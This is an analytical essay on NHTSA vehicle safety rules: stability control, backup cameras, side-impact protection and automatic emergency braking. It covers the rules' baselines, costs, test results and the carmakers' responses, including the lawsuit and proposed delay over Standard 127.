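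NHTSA kept the understeer requirement rather than drop it or delay the whole rule. It planned to enforce the requirement by checking that the car had the necessary hardware and asking the manufacturer for engineering documents explaining when and how the software corrects understeer. The agency argued that manufacturers were unlikely to remove a function when they had to install all the parts for it anyway. That is plausible, but enforcement of the understeer requirement still depends largely on the manufacturer's own account of its system.

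### How many vehicles the rule added

NHTSA credits the rule with 1,547 to 2,534 of the 5,300 to 9,600 lives that ESC would save each year, assuming that adoption would have stayed at 71% without the rule. Mashaw and Harfst instead extend the industry's trend and estimate that adoption would have reached 100% between 2012 and 2015 without a rule. Ford had announced in September 2006 that all its light vehicles would have ESC by model year 2010.

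The table below compares these baselines with an S-shaped one. Each entry is the number of vehicles that get ESC only because of the rule, as a share of one year's sales. The late end of Mashaw and Harfst's range matches a straight line. Planned adoption rises by an average of 7.25 percentage points a year from 2007 to 2011, when it reaches 71%, and at that pace it would reach 100% in 2015. The S-shaped baseline is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through 29% in 2006 and 71% in 2011. It gives 12%, 17% and 22% for 2003 to 2005, close to the actual 10%, 16% and 19%.

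| Model year | Frozen at 71% | S-curve | Straight line to 2015 | Full adoption in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 29% | 22% | 22% | 0 |
| 2013 | 29% | 17% | 15% | 0 |
| 2014 | 29% | 12% | 7% | 0 |
| 2015 | 29% | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| 2016–2021, combined | 174% | 19% | 0 | 0 |
| Ten-year total | 290% | 79% | 44% | 0 |
| Vehicles | 49 million | 13 million | 7 million | 0 |
| Lives saved | 15,500–25,300 | 4,200–6,900 | 2,300–3,800 | 0 |

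The vehicle counts use NHTSA's assumption of 17 million sales a year. The last row covers the added vehicles' full lifetimes and assumes that each saves as many lives as NHTSA expected on average. It also assumes full compliance from 2012, although the rule gave an extra year to companies that finish or modify vehicles built by others.

The S-curve seems the most realistic of the four, because adoption would have slowed among the last vehicles without ESC. Manufacturers planned to build 14% of their 2011 passenger cars with neither ESC nor anti-lock brakes. Adding ESC to a car that already had anti-lock brakes cost about $111, but these cars needed both systems, which cost $479. They were probably among the cheapest cars on sale, where an extra $479 matters most. If manufacturers had never voluntarily added ESC to the 7% of all light vehicles with neither system, the rule would still be adding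 it to about 1.2 million vehicles a year. On the S-curve, though, the rule's effect over ten years is only about a quarter of its effect under the frozen baseline.

The table leaves out the phase-in years. NHTSA projected that 61%, 80% and 92% of vehicles would have ESC in model years 2009, 2010 and 2011 under the final schedule, compared with the planned 60%, 64% and 71%. If these figures are right, the rule added ESC to about 6.5 million more vehicles before 2012, equal to 38% of a year's sales.

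That is probably too much. NHTSA also projected 79% for 2010 under the weaker schedule it first proposed, which would not have required any of the six large manufacturers to exceed its plans for that year. The smaller manufacturers had only 13% of the market, so even going from no ESC to the required 60% would have raised the total by just 8 points, not the 15 between 64% and 79%. The later projection therefore seems to rest on more ambitious plans than the 71% baseline. Ford's announcement, which NHTSA mentions beside the projection, may be the reason. If so, the baseline was out of date before the rule came out.

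The rule was still worth its cost. NHTSA estimated a net cost of roughly $180,000 to $450,000 per life saved, counting injuries as fractions of a life, and valued a life at about $3.75 million. A lower estimate of how many vehicles gained stability control because of the rule reduces both costs and benefits, so the cost per life saved changes much less than the totals. Even if all of those vehicles had also needed anti-lock brakes, the cost per life saved would have stayed below $1.5 million.

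The benefits also take a long time to arrive. By NHTSA's mileage estimates, a car does about 77% of its lifetime driving in its first ten years, and a light truck about 69%. If sales held steady, vehicles built before the 2012 deadline would still account for roughly a quarter of all driving in 2021, and some of them have no ESC. The estimate of 5,300 to 9,600 lives saved a year applies once the vehicles without ESC are gone.

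### Public Citizen's objection

The consumer group Public Citizen thought the rule required too little. Its president, Joan Claybrook, had run NHTSA from 1977 to 1981, during the fights over truck brakes and airbags. Claybrook (2007), in *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers*, welcomed the faster phase-in and the addition of engine control but complained that the required system was "less sophisticated than every ESC system currently installed." The rule included no understeer test and did not require roll stability control, which brakes an outside front wheel when an SUV is about to tip over. She argued that the estimate of lives saved was too high because it was based on the better systems already on the road, which manufacturers might now stop selling. In its comments on the proposal, Public Citizen had warned that manufacturers might strip features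 from their cheapest models.

NHTSA's estimate that electronic stability control (ESC) reduced SUV rollovers by 84% did not depend on roll stability control, which first appeared on a 2003 Volvo and was not on any vehicle in the agency's crash study. Roll stability control also briefly turns the vehicle away from where the driver is steering, and the agency wanted evidence before requiring it. Traction control, another common extra, helps a car get moving on a slippery road but does not improve stability if ESC can already reduce engine power.

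The standard ruled out the weaker two-wheel version of ESC, which General Motors had sold in some cars. The two-wheel version cost about $10 less than the four-wheel kind, according to NHTSA, but GM had already replaced it by model year 2006. GM's switch is evidence against Claybrook's fear, since a large manufacturer chose the better system before any rule required it. After the rule, no manufacturer could go back to the cheaper one.

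Her concern about software is more convincing. Consumers Union, which publishes Consumer Reports, had tested 179 vehicles with ESC since 1998 and found that some systems reacted slowly or helped only in certain situations. It wanted NHTSA to model the standard on the best performers. A test that 98% of existing systems could pass does little to distinguish the best systems from adequate ones. A manufacturer could not save much by removing hardware, but it could spend less time tuning the system for each model, and the car might still pass.

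## Backup cameras: the 2014 rule

NHTSA required backup cameras because Congress had ordered it to do something about drivers who back over people. By the agency's own estimates, the cameras cost more than their measurable benefits were worth. NHTSA also had no crash records for them like those showing that stability control saved many lives at a low cost.

The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act, named after a toddler who died when a vehicle backed over him in a driveway, became law in February 2008. It required NHTSA to expand the area that drivers can detect behind their vehicles, and let the agency choose among mirrors, sensors, cameras and other technology. The law covered all new vehicles with a loaded weight of up to 10,000 pounds, except motorcycles and trailers. NHTSA had to issue a final rule by February 28, 2011, and manufacturers would then have at most four years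 to comply fully.

About 210 people a year died and 15,000 were injured when light vehicles backed over them, according to NHTSA. Most of these crashes happened off public roads, in places such as driveways and parking lots. Children under five accounted for 39% of the deaths and people aged 70 or older for 29%.

### Three years late

| Date | Step | New vehicles with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | Proposal, with full compliance by September 2014 | About 20% |
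| February 2011 | Original deadline for the final rule | About 20% |
| March 2014 | Final rule | About 57% |
| May 2018 | Full compliance | 73% expected without the rule |

The Secretary of Transportation could postpone the deadline by writing to Congress, and did so repeatedly, finally to January 2015. NHTSA first wanted time to hold a public hearing, then to read the comments, and then to run more experiments with drivers. Finally, it looked for crashes involving vehicles that already had cameras, found only two, and decided not to wait for more. Carmakers had presented their own cost-benefit analysis to the White House budget office in December 2011, and Public Citizen wrote a rebuttal.

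In 2013, NHTSA added backup cameras to the recommended features in its consumer ratings. The Federal Register notice announcing the change also removed stability control from the list, because every new light vehicle now had to have it. NHTSA said that listing cameras was not a substitute for finishing the camera rule.

NHTSA (2014) announced the final rule on March 31. Each large manufacturer had to put cameras in at least 10% of its vehicles from May 2016, 40% from May 2017 and all of them from May 2018. NHTSA had raised the minimums for stability control when it saw that manufacturers were already exceeding them. For cameras, it kept the 10% and 40% minimums from its 2010 proposal, even though more than half of new vehicles had cameras by 2014. It also took the full four years that Congress allowed, so the phase-in cannot have added many cameras before the 100% requirement took effect.

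### What the camera must show

The amended Standard 111 requires a view of a zone 10 feet wide and 20 feet long directly behind the vehicle. NHTSA chose that length partly because, in 77% of 58 crashes it investigated, the vehicle traveled less than 20 feet before hitting someone. To test the view, NHTSA places seven cylinders around the edge of the zone, each 32 inches tall, about the height of an 18-month-old child. The display must show the whole of each of the five cylinders that stand 10 or 20 feet back. The other two stand a foot behind the bumper, and the display only has to show a 6-inch-wide strip of each. Safety groups objected that this could leave blind spots close to the vehicle.

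The cylinders must also look large enough to recognize. The farthest three must span an average of at least 5 minutes of arc, or a twelfth of a degree, at the driver's eye. On a screen 700 millimeters away, that works out as:

width on screen = 700 mm × tan(1/12°) ≈ 1 mm

The image must appear within 2 seconds after the driver selects reverse and disappear soon after the vehicle starts moving forward. The outside parts must withstand salt spray, humidity and heat.

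When NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard, Rearview Mirrors* (2010) proposed most of these requirements, the agency believed that most, if not all, cameras on sale already met them. Manufacturers replied that many did not. Some systems started too slowly if the driver shifted into reverse right after starting the car, and others showed too small an image or stayed on too long. NHTSA concluded that the vast majority of cameras showed the required zone but most failed at least one other requirement.

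The agency then made the rule easier to meet. It dropped a brightness requirement and required only the correct field of view until May 2018, so that manufacturers could meet the other requirements during normal redesigns. The final test also gives the computer time to start, because the driver selects reverse 4 to 6 seconds after opening the door. A quicker driver may still start backing before a compliant camera shows anything. In one of the two camera crashes that NHTSA found, the driver of a 2010 BMW X5 began reversing before the picture appeared and hit a pedestrian, who had no significant injury.

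The camera rule therefore required more improvement to existing equipment than the stability control rule did. NHTSA's estimate of lives saved covers only vehicles that would otherwise have had no camera, so it leaves out any benefit from improving cameras that manufacturers were already installing.

### Whether drivers use the picture

A camera prevents a crash only if the victim comes into view early enough, the system shows the victim and the driver reacts in time. NHTSA multiplied the probabilities of these three events:

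effectiveness = avoidable crashes × detection × driver response

The agency reviewed 50 real crashes and judged that a perfectly attentive driver could have avoided 76% of them with a 130-degree camera and 90% with a 180-degree one. It set the detection rate at 100% because a camera shows whatever is in its view. To measure driver response, it had people back a minivan or a sedan toward an unexpected obstacle with a picture of a child on it. The table gives the share of drivers who hit the obstacle.

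| Test | No camera | Display in dashboard | Display in mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minivan, pop-up obstacle, laboratory | 100% of 12 | 58% of 12 | 30% of 10 |
| Minivan, pop-up obstacle, day care center | 100% of 36 | 61% of 36 | 52% of 23 |
| Sedan, pop-up obstacle | Not tested | 67% of 36 | Not tested |
| Sedan, obstacle moving from the side | 91% of 56 | 69% of 51 | Not tested |

Cameras clearly helped, but in five of the six groups with cameras, more than half of the drivers still hit the obstacle. Drivers with displays in the mirror did better than those with displays in the dashboard, although the groups were small. The rule allows either location. NHTSA settled on a driver response of 37%, which gives an overall effectiveness of 28% to 33%.

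The alternatives to cameras did much worse. NHTSA put the effectiveness of parking sensors at 8%. Drivers often heard the warning, paused, saw nothing and carried on. In 20 tests of extra mirrors at the rear of the vehicle, no driver avoided the obstacle. The law had left the choice of technology open, but only cameras worked well enough to satisfy it.

NHTSA relied on experiments because few vehicles on the road had cameras. In 2011, cameras were in about 20% of new vehicles but only 2.8% of all vehicles in use. Early insurance data were inconclusive. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research group, compared claims for Mercedes-Benz and Mazda models with and without cameras. It found no significant difference for Mercedes. Mazdas with cameras had more collision claims but fewer large injury claims, which may mean they hit fewer pedestrians. The Mercedes data did not show whether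 a car was in reverse when it crashed, and backovers are such a small share of all claims that a real reduction could easily be missed. NHTSA was right to give these results little weight, but it had no better evidence from the road.

### From 95 lives a year to 13

NHTSA's 2010 proposal estimated that cameras would save 95 to 112 lives a year, but the final rule lowered the estimate to 13 to 15. The table lists the reasons for the drop separately, using NHTSA's figures for the first and last two rows.

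| Estimate of lives saved per year | 130-degree camera | 180-degree camera |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 proposal: 228 deaths a year, 42% or 49% effectiveness | 95 | 112 |
| With newer crash data: 210 deaths a year | 88 | 103 |
| With newer experiments: 28% or 33% effectiveness | 58 | 69 |
| Without the cameras expected anyway | 13 | 15 |

The 2010 figure covered all cameras, including those already in a fifth of new vehicles. The comparable figure from 2014 is 58 to 69. Estimated effectiveness fell because the first estimate of driver response, 55%, came from only 22 people, and drivers tested later did worse.

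In this order, voluntary adoption accounts for about 55% of the total drop. If it is counted first, it accounts for about 90%, because it then applies to more lives. But the new experiments would have cut the estimate by a third even if no manufacturer had added a camera after 2010.

The estimated annual cost fell from $1.9–2.7 billion to $546–620 million, also mainly because more vehicles already had cameras. The number that would need them added to meet the rule dropped from about 13.3 million a year to 4.3 million. Cameras had also become cheaper. After a study that took systems apart and priced the pieces, NHTSA put a full system at $132 to $142, down from $159 to $203.

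The cost per life saved nevertheless rose from $11.8–$19.7 million to $15.9–$26.3 million, counting injuries as fractions of a life. Rising adoption has little effect on this figure, but lower effectiveness raises it by reducing the benefits without changing the costs. By the same measure, stability control cost less than half a million dollars per life saved.

### Why the last vehicles are expensive

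Adding a camera to a vehicle that already has a suitable screen costs $43 to $45. Many vehicles already had screens for navigation and entertainment, and manufacturers generally offered cameras as paid options or on more expensive models. Most of the vehicles still without cameras needed a screen as well. NHTSA's total cost figure works out to about $126 to $144 for each vehicle without a camera, close to the price of a full system.

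The vehicles still without cameras may also have been less dangerous than average. Pickups and SUVs made up 33% of light vehicles but 60% of backover deaths, while passenger cars made up 57% of vehicles and 28% of deaths. Manufacturers had put more of their cameras on larger vehicles. NHTSA assumed that a camera does the same amount of good on any vehicle, so it probably overestimated the deaths that would be prevented by adding cameras to the remaining ones.

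Carmakers had wanted the rule to focus on the highest-risk vehicles. NHTSA estimated in 2010 that leaving out passenger cars would save 70 to 83 lives instead of 95 to 112, at less than half the cost. But it concluded that the law did not let it exempt passenger cars.

### Demand, anticipation and delay

NHTSA got its 73% baseline by estimating from the models on offer that 57% of 2014 vehicles would have a camera, then extending the historical trend to 2018. By 2014, adoption had jumped above its 2008–2012 trend, which would have reached only about 45% in 2018. NHTSA's alternative baseline of 59% is halfway between 45% and 73% because it attributes half of the jump to the market.

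There is good evidence that consumers wanted backup cameras. By 2013, Honda had made them standard on 94% of its vehicles. Some manufacturers were adding them without waiting for a redesign, and analysts expected rapid growth in sales of kits that owners install themselves.

But manufacturers also had good reason to prepare for a rule. The 2010 proposal would have required cameras in 40% of each company's vehicles from September 2013 and in all of them a year later. An engineer working on a 2014 model in 2011 could not have known that the rule would be three years late. If the whole jump came from such preparation, the law and the rule together would account for cameras in 55% of new vehicles in 2018, about twice the official share. The evidence of demand makes that unlikely, but the timing suggests that the 73% baseline is too high.

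The delay also reduced the effect attributable to the rule. Under the proposed schedule, every new vehicle would have had a camera from September 2014. If adoption instead rose evenly from 57% in model year 2014 to 73% in 2018, then 39% of new vehicles lacked a camera in 2015, 35% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 27% in the eight months before the May 2018 deadline. At 16 million sales a year, about 20 million vehicles were sold without cameras. By NHTSA's estimate of effectiveness, cameras would have saved roughly 70 to 85 lives over those vehicles' lifetimes.

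The official comparison begins in 2018, so it omits those lives. A regulator that waits for the market to adopt a technology can issue a cheaper rule and accurately report that the rule changes little, even though an earlier one would have changed much more.

### The case for a rule that fails its cost test

In the final rule, NHTSA valued the benefits at $265 million to $396 million a year, well below the costs. Its figures imply a value of roughly $10 million per life, so the rule failed the usual cost-benefit test even at the agency's most favorable estimate of $15.9 million per life saved. NHTSA said that Congress had required it to act and that cameras were the most cost-effective technology available. It also argued that the test omitted many important considerations.

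One such consideration was the age of the victims. Congress had singled out small children in the law, and families raised the issue at a public hearing in March 2011. KidsAndCars.org, a safety group, said the child was a direct relative of the driver in 70% of its cases. Patrick Ivison, who was 16, described living with the injuries he had suffered as a toddler. Many drivers had walked around the back of the vehicle shortly before the crash, which suggests that careful parents have these accidents too.

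NHTSA had cited a survey in which people's willingness to pay implied a value of $12 million to $15 million for a child's life and $6 million to $10 million for an adult's. The age argument cannot justify the rule on its own, because even the highest of these values is below the lowest cost per life in the final rule, and most of the victims were not young children.

NHTSA also cited easier parking and the grief of parents who accidentally kill their own children, which the standard value of a life does not include. Preventing that grief and making parking easier would together have to be worth about $37 to $73 per vehicle to cover the rule's net cost, spread over the 4.3 million vehicles it affects. The rule could pass a cost-benefit test on those terms, largely because of the parking benefit. A buyer who refuses to pay $140 for a camera may still get $50 worth of convenience from it, and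 Public Citizen described drivers who had cameras as "enthusiastic supporters."

The other argument is fairness. Without a rule, the vehicles still lacking cameras in 2018 would mostly have been cheap ones, which are no less dangerous to a child behind them than expensive ones. The child has no say in which car the driver buys. NHTSA was also concerned about the quality of cameras on low-cost models.

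It is less clear that the rule is fair to buyers, because a person who can barely afford a new car has to pay for the camera and perhaps a screen. People who buy older used cars avoid that cost but wait longer for the protection. NHTSA did not expect every vehicle on the road to have a camera until about 2054.

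## Side airbags and automatic emergency braking: two industry pledges and the rules that followed

NHTSA had to rely on production plans and sales trends to estimate what carmakers would do without a rule on stability control or backup cameras. For two other technologies, carmakers made public pledges. In December 2003 they pledged to improve head protection in side crashes, which in practice meant fitting side airbags, and in 2015 and 2016 they pledged to make automatic emergency braking standard. A federal rule followed each pledge. Carmakers accepted the side airbag rule after asking for changes, but they challenged the braking rule in court.

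### The side airbag pledge and Standard 214

The hood and engine compartment absorb much of the force in a frontal crash, but in a side crash only a door separates the occupant from whatever hits the car, with only a window beside the head. Curtain airbags drop down to cover the windows, and smaller airbags in the seat or door cushion the chest.

Under the 2003 pledge, half of the participating companies' new vehicles would provide the promised head protection by September 2007 and all of them by September 2009. NHTSA proposed its own rule only six months after the pledge. Designing a crash test, choosing dummies and estimating costs usually take longer than that, so the agency had almost certainly started before the pledge. The carmakers probably knew a rule was coming and may have made the pledge partly to get ahead of it.

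In 2005 Congress ordered NHTSA to finish the rule. The agency did so in September 2007 with *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Protection in Interior Impact* (2007), which added a pole test to Standard 214, the side-impact standard. In this test, the car slides sideways into a rigid pole, which concentrates the force on a narrow strip of the car and can strike the head directly, as a tree or lamppost would. The older test uses a moving barrier, which spreads the force along the side.

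The pledge concerned protecting the driver's head, while the rule also covered the front passenger and set limits on injuries to the chest and abdomen. The rule introduced a more advanced dummy the size of an average man and another the size of a small woman. Under the heading "Beyond the voluntary commitment," NHTSA (2007) explained why the tests needed the smaller dummy.

Carmakers had little reason to fight the rule, because they had already promised most of the hardware. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet (2007) reported that experts expected most new vehicles to need side airbags with head protection to comply. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, then the main carmakers' association, responded to the rule by pointing to its members' pledge. Mashaw and Harfst classed the side impact rule, like the stability control standard, as a codification of industry practice.

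The Alliance objected to some details. It petitioned NHTSA to use a different dummy, the WorldSID, but the agency refused because it could improve the test with the dummy it had chosen "without further delay." The phase-in was due to start in September 2009, with model year 2010, but after carmakers petitioned again, NHTSA delayed the start by a year (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Protection in Interior Impact*, 2008). By then, every new vehicle was supposed to have head protection under the pledge, so the rule mainly added better protection for the rest of the body and for passengers.

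### The automatic braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, a camera or both to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how quickly the car is closing on it. The system first warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver does nothing or adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently.

NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by auto insurers, negotiated the braking pledge with carmakers. By March 2016, 20 companies with more than 99% of the US market had joined. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), each agreed to put automatic braking in at least 95% of its vehicles with a loaded weight of up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and up to 10,000 pounds by 2026.

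All 20 companies met the first target several years ago. The five that make vehicles in the heavier class, which includes large pickups such as the Ford F-250, have also met the second. Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan met it early, and Stellantis, which makes Ram trucks, met it in the last permitted year, ending in August 2026. Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis fitted the system to all their heavier vehicles, although the pledge did not require that. A company could have left out most of its big pickups and still complied if it sold enough smaller vehicles.

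But the pledge required little braking. A system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A system that slowed a car from 12 mph to 2 mph could therefore qualify even if it did not brake in the 25 mph test. The pledge did not require systems to detect pedestrians.

Only about 1% of the fatal rear-end crashes caused by light vehicles in 2019 happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule that followed the pledge. About 90% of the light vehicles built in 2022 had some form of automatic braking, but only about 65% met the somewhat harder tests in NHTSA's consumer ratings.

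Many systems were much better than the pledge required, partly because IIHS kept making its ratings harder to earn. It introduced a pedestrian test in 2019, later added a nighttime version, and in 2024 replaced its original vehicle-to-vehicle test with one run at higher speeds. IIHS reports that most current systems can detect pedestrians.

### What Standard 127 requires

In November 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to require automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles. The order covered collisions with vehicles and objects ahead. NHTSA used its general powers under the 1966 safety law to extend the requirement to pedestrians, and it issued the rule as Standard 127 in May 2024.

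| | Pledge | Standard 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, driver does not brake | Slow by 10 mph in one test, at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | No contact at up to 50 mph |
| Car ahead, driver brakes too gently | No requirement | No contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrian in daylight or darkness | No requirement | No contact at up to 40 mph |
| Unnecessary braking | No requirement | Two tests |
| Share of vehicles | 95% | 100% |

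In the tests with a car ahead, that car may be stopped, moving slowly or braking. The pedestrian dummy may cross the road, stand in it or walk along it. To check for unnecessary braking, testers drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars. The system must also apply the brakes for vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, although NHTSA does not test it at those speeds. Manufacturers may not install a switch just to turn the system off, except in police vehicles.

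The tests in darkness matter because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Buyers have less reason to pay for pedestrian detection than for a system that protects the people inside the car. NHTSA doubted that consumer ratings would spread pedestrian detection as quickly as they had spread automatic braking to avoid other vehicles.

The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. Of that, $282 million would pay for better software in every vehicle, and $72 million would pay for a second sensor in the 5% of vehicles that needed one. At 16 million sales a year, that is about $18 per vehicle for the software and about $90 for each added sensor. The cost per life saved, counting injuries as fractions of a life, was $550,000 to $680,000, a small fraction of the figure for backup cameras.

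### Six cars on the test track

In 2023 NHTSA tested six new models under the conditions it had proposed for the rule, and none passed every test. For three of the tests, the table shows the highest speed at which each car avoided the target. In the stopped-car test, a speed counts only if the car avoided the target in every trial.

| Model | Stopped car, driver does not brake | Pedestrian standing in the road, dark | Pedestrian walking along the road, dark |
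|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 50 mph | 34 mph | 40 mph |
| Toyota Corolla Hybrid | 50 mph | 34 mph | 40 mph |
| Mazda CX-90 | 37 mph | 34 mph | 37 mph |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | 31 mph | 31 mph | 37 mph |
| Ford F-150 Lightning | 31 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| Nissan Pathfinder | 31 mph | 12 mph | None |
| BMW iX | None | 34 mph | 25 mph |

The results in the dark are for low-beam headlights. With high beams, every model avoided the standing pedestrian at 34 mph, and all but the Nissan avoided the walking one at 37 mph or more.

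The Corolla, the cheapest car in the group, nearly passed. It avoided the pedestrian in every test and failed only the hardest test with another car, in which both cars travel at 50 mph, 12 meters apart, and the one in front brakes hard. The Corolla hit the car in front in three of five trials, at 2 to 3 mph.

The other cars failed in different ways. The Hyundai braked hard for a stopped car at 37 mph but still hit it at about 1 to 2 mph, so it needed only a small improvement. The BMW sometimes did not brake at all. At 25 mph, it avoided the stopped car in three of five trials and hit it at essentially full speed in the other two. With its strongest regenerative braking on, which slows an electric car by using the motor as a generator, the BMW avoided the stopped car in every trial up to 50 mph.

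Six models are too few to estimate what share of all cars on sale would pass, but NHTSA acknowledged in the rule that most vehicles did not yet meet all the requirements. By contrast, nearly all stability control systems could already pass the 2007 test. Standard 127 therefore codified the use of automatic braking but also forced carmakers to make it work better.

### The argument over practicability

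The 1966 law requires standards to be practicable, and carmakers argued that the automatic braking rule was not. They supported automatic braking but opposed the requirement to avoid all contact at higher speeds. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which had succeeded the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, and several carmakers wanted NHTSA to require full avoidance at lower speeds and only that the system slow the car at higher speeds. MEMA, an association of parts suppliers, suggested 25 mph as the dividing line.

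Their most interesting argument was that a driver can also avoid a crash by steering. A car moving at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a must start braking at least this many seconds before it would reach a stopped car:

time needed to brake = v / 2a

The time needed to swerve does not depend on speed. If the car has to move sideways by a distance y and can accelerate sideways at a rate s, then:

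time needed to swerve = √(2y / s)

Suppose the car can brake at 8 meters per second squared, can accelerate sideways at 5 meters per second squared and has to move over by 2 meters. Swerving takes 0.9 seconds. At 25 mph, the system can start braking 0.7 seconds before the crash and still stop in time, and by then it is too late to swerve. At 50 mph, it must start 1.4 seconds before, when the driver still has half a second left to begin steering around the obstacle. If the system waits until that half second has passed, the car will still hit the obstacle at about 30 mph.

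On these assumptions, a system that always stops in time will, above about 32 mph, sometimes brake for a driver who was about to change lanes. Honda and Nissan warned that this would cause more false alarms. Honda added that its systems would have to brake before they had reliably recognized the obstacle, and that carmakers would need to redesign them completely. The objection is weaker for the tests above 50 mph, because the driver is already braking in those tests.

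Carmakers also worried about consistency. A car that avoids contact 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting through 20 trials without any contact. At 95%, the chance falls to 36%. A manufacturer that wants to be confident of passing therefore needs a system that almost never fails, and a model that doesn't comply can be recalled. The Alliance complained that NHTSA had run too few high-speed trials to show that any car could perform so consistently.

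Some companies and safety groups disagreed. Luminar, which makes laser sensors for cars and stood to gain from a demanding rule, said existing technology could meet the no-contact requirement. IIHS reported that some cars on sale already avoided collisions at 43 mph, the highest speed it tested. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of insurers and safety groups, pointed out that the tests take place in nearly ideal conditions, so a car that barely passes on a track will do worse on a real road.

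NHTSA kept the no-contact requirement. It replied that a standard can be practicable even if no existing car meets every part of it, and cited the 1972 airbag ruling. Carmakers had won that case, but the court had also recognized NHTSA's power to force new technology. The agency argued that the Corolla's results showed the requirements were achievable, and it gave carmakers just over five years to meet them. It had originally proposed three to four years, and carmakers had asked for as many as eight.

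The Corolla is good evidence that an inexpensive car can stop in time, but weaker evidence that it can avoid false alarms. A system that does well in two track tests for unnecessary braking might still brake unnecessarily in traffic, because the tests cannot cover everything a car meets in years of driving.

### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance and several manufacturers asked NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider the rule. The agency made some changes that November but left most of it alone. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) quotes the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, who called the rule "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive.

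On January 17, 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. Three days later, the new Trump administration told agencies to review rules that had not yet taken effect. In February 2025, the court put the case on hold at the government's request, which the Alliance did not oppose. The case was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues.

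On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The agency explained in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that early tests of model year 2025 vehicles had found problems at high speed and in poor light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected."

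These tests are weak evidence of what carmakers could achieve by 2029. Manufacturers had largely finished designing their 2025 models before NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024, so the cars mostly reflect what the industry was doing without it. If carmakers had to redesign their systems to comply, few of those improvements would have reached the market yet.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group argues that an industry with some form of automatic braking in 90% of its new cars should be able to meet the original deadline. The 90% figure is weak evidence for this, because it includes systems that do no more than the pledge required. The group also finds it odd that the government wants to speed up the arrival of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking, while giving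 ordinary cars more time. Self-driving cars show that the technology exists, but they can carry more expensive sensors than a family car.

If no vehicle met the standard before its deadline, a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths, by NHTSA's estimate. The actual number should be lower, because the agency expects many models to comply early as manufacturers redesign them.

The proposal keeps the main speed requirements, and a later deadline still gives suppliers a reason to improve their systems. Truck brake makers lost that reason in 1978, when the court struck down the requirement. But NHTSA is also asking for evidence on whether the standard is practicable and how often cars brake unnecessarily, which could lead to weaker tests. The public will have 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The 2029 deadline remains the law until NHTSA issues a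 final rule.

### Whether opposition follows the gap between rule and practice

The stability control and camera rules help to show why carmakers fought one standard and accepted the others.

| Rule | How common the feature was | How existing versions compared with the rule | Carmakers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control, 2007 | Planned for 71% of 2011 vehicles | About 98% would pass | Asked for an easier test, did not sue |
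| Side impact, 2007 | Promised for all vehicles by September 2009 | Pledge covered only the driver's head | Asked for another dummy and more time, did not sue |
| Backup cameras, 2014 | 57% of 2014 vehicles | Most failed at least one requirement | Asked for easier requirements, did not sue |
| Automatic braking, 2024 | About 90% of 2022 vehicles | None of six models passed every test | Asked NHTSA to reconsider, then sued |

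The share of vehicles that already have a feature does not predict whether a rule requiring it will draw a lawsuit. The automatic braking rule drew one, even though the feature was more common than stability control or cameras had been when NHTSA issued those rules. Whether existing systems can meet the requirements is a better predictor. Most existing cameras also fell short, but NHTSA eased that rule to suit manufacturers' redesign schedules.

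Expected cost is also a poor predictor of whether carmakers will oppose a rule. NHTSA estimated that the braking rule would cost little more than a third as much per year as the stability control rule. Carmakers may have thought this estimate was much too low, since they disputed the agency's assumption that most vehicles already had the necessary hardware. They may also have worried more about recalls and angry drivers than about the price of the parts, and Bozzella's complaint was partly that the rule would annoy drivers. Drivers rarely notice stability control, but a car that brakes hard for no reason could make them as angry as the ignition interlock did.

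Carmakers had already made the lawsuit's objections in their comments on the 2023 proposal, and they asked NHTSA to reconsider the final rule five months before the 2024 election. Politics therefore cannot explain their opposition, though it may explain the timing of the lawsuit, which the Alliance filed three days before a more sympathetic administration took office.

The Alliance sued over a standard that required clearly more than carmakers were already doing. This fits the pattern Mashaw and Harfst describe, in which major carmakers stopped suing once NHTSA mostly required existing practice, though one lawsuit cannot establish a general rule.

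### Whether a pledge speeds up a mandate or delays it

NHTSA finished the side impact rule less than four years after the industry's pledge, but the braking rule took more than eight years. NHTSA was already preparing a side impact proposal when the industry made its pledge, and it continued despite the pledge. It did not propose a braking standard until June 2023, more than seven years after the braking pledge and 19 months after Congress had ordered one.

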